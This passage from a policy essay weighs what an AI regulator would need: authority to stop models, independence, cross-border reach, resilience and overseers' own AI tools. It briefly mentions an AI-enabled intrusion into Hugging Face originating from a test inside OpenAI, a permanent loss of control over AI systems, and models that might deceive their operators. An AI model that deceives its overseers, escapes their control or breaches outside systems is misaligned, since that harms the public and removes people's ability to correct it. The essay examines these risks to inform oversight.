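Regulated companies respond to penalties they expect, as the polluters in Gujarat did. An AI regulator's authority would have to cover training and internal use, because a model can cause harm before its release. The regulator would also have to act early, since nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, and this consultation could take too long in an emergency.

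Strong powers would also lead to mistakes. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a regulator's tests detect 90 per cent of those but wrongly flag 10 per cent of the safe ones. The regulator would stop 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so about five in six stops would be mistakes. If a second, equally accurate team independently retested the flagged models, and the regulator stopped only those that failed again, it would stop about 16 dangerous models and 10 safe ones. However, it would let about four dangerous models through instead of two. This is a good reason to keep the first stop brief and use it to run more tests.

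A government could also abuse the power by punishing a company or helping its rivals. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, records the industry's fear that the voluntary American review would become mandatory. The export controls on Anthropic's models followed ten days later. Published standards, written reasons and quick access to a court would make abuse harder, but they would also take time.

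Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still prefers government authority, despite its problems, to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

### Independence under pressure

An institution can look independent until it has to make an expensive decision. International reviewers judged Japan's nuclear regulator to be effectively independent less than four years before the Fukushima accident. A better sign of independence is a record of decisions that displeased people who could punish the institution, such as the FDA's refusal to rush the approval of thalidomide. An AI institute could build such a record by publishing unwelcome findings about developers in its own country.

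Competition makes that pressure worse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how companies that want everyone to slow down fear doing so alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. A regulator that delays one developer will face complaints that it is handing the market to another. It could answer them more easily if the same rule applied to every developer.

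There is good evidence that dependence distorts judgement, including evidence from Gujarat's auditors and Moody's bond ratings, but much less about which legal arrangement would protect an AI regulator from a determined president, especially since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

### Reach across borders

A national regulator can directly delay only the developers under its control. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A government that blocked a dangerous closed model might therefore have only a few months before people could download a similarly capable one.

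Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Fudan University describes a proposal for frontier laboratories in several countries to pause together, subject to verification. A laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its broader safety aims.

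The best precedent for such cooperation is the protection of the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. They tightened the agreement several times, and every member of the United Nations joined. When factories in eastern China broke the ban on one chemical in the 2010s, scientists detected the gas in the atmosphere, and emissions later fell.

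AI would be harder to control than the chemicals that were banned for damaging the ozone layer. Industry had found substitutes for those chemicals, and the damage built up over decades. Inspectors could look for large data centres, but they could not detect a hidden training run by sampling the air, as they can with the chemicals.

### Resilience or prevention

Some scholars think society does better by preparing to recover from harm than by trying to predict it. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people who try to prevent every imagined danger waste resources on many that never appear, leaving them with less wealth and experience for dealing with those that do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI's effects to unfold over decades because organisations adopt new tools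 slowly, and warned that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

Earlier technologies give this view some support. American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles in the early 1920s to between one and two today, as governments and manufacturers improved roads, cars and driving rules. But they learned from very many crashes, each too small to prevent society from correcting its mistakes. Slow adoption also offers little protection against attackers, who do not need an organisation's approval to use a new model. The Hugging Face intrusion required no adoption, since it came from a test inside OpenAI.

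Preparation and prevention can work together. At Three Mile Island, prevention failed, but the containment building kept nearly all the radiation inside. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Prevention that halves this chance reduces it to 0.5 per cent. Preparation that contains nine in ten disasters reduces the chance of an uncontained one to 0.1 per cent. Using both reduces that chance to 0.05 per cent, provided they do not fail for the same reason.

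Useful backups against AI-enabled cyberattacks include offline copies of important data and manual controls for power and water systems. Constantin reports that Britain's cyber security agency responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. Such work takes time, which is one reason to slow AI development. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to control the pace to give society "enough time" to harden itself.

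Resilience still requires prediction, because somebody must decide what to prepare for. British officials prepared for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. Resilience is also least useful against the permanent outcomes that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. Offline records would help hospitals recover from an attack, but they would not restore control over an AI system that people had permanently lost the ability to correct. The more likely a harm is to be irreversible, the stronger the case for preventing it, even when predictions of that harm are uncertain.

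### Overseers with AI of their own

Regulators could also use AI to keep pace. AI agents can search thousands of records, suggest new tests and repeat old ones overnight, though METR and Redwood Research found that they make errors. Developers have the same advantage and usually get it first. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. A regulator with weaker models or much less computing power would still fall behind.

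Others doubt that any institution can judge a system more capable than itself, though people do check work they could not have done themselves. For example, a proof-checking program can confirm a proof that no mathematician had managed to find, because it has an exact standard for a correct proof. Nobody has an equally exact standard for a model that will never deceive its operators. Levy and Perl report that methods for proving exact properties of neural networks become impractical beyond a few thousand artificial neurons. Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend research into AI systems whose safety people can verify, but these would have to compete with systems built without that constraint.

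The objection is a reason for caution more than for having no regulator. A regulator that cannot judge a system can still refuse permission. But refusing a more useful system means giving up more benefits, and a regulator that could never be satisfied would face strong pressure to grant permission anyway.

### Which conditions have evidence behind them

| Condition | Evidence that it matters | What still rests on argument |
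|---|---|---|
| Reviews that end in time | Release intervals and test results from 2026 | That a 30-day review would find the danger |
| Knowledge without past disasters | Risk models and fixed tests in aviation and nuclear power | That anyone can build reliable equivalents for AI |
| Authority to stop | The response to severe penalties in Gujarat | That officials would use it quickly and fairly |
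| Independence | The Gujarat audits and the change in bond ratings | That a legal design could protect it in a crisis |
| Reach across borders | The Montreal Protocol | That inspectors could find hidden AI development |
| Fallback measures | The containment building at Three Mile Island | That they would help against a permanent loss of control |

The evidence is strongest for independence, because it comes from a randomised experiment and a natural experiment. It is weaker for authority, because nobody assigned the penalties at random. The evidence for reach and fallback measures comes mostly from individual cases in which many other things also went right.

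All of this evidence comes from harms that people survived and could study. Applying it to an irreversible catastrophe requires assuming that institutions which fail at smaller tasks would also fail at larger ones. That assumption is reasonable, but a regulator could meet all six conditions in ordinary cases and still fail against a danger that developed faster than its staff could act.
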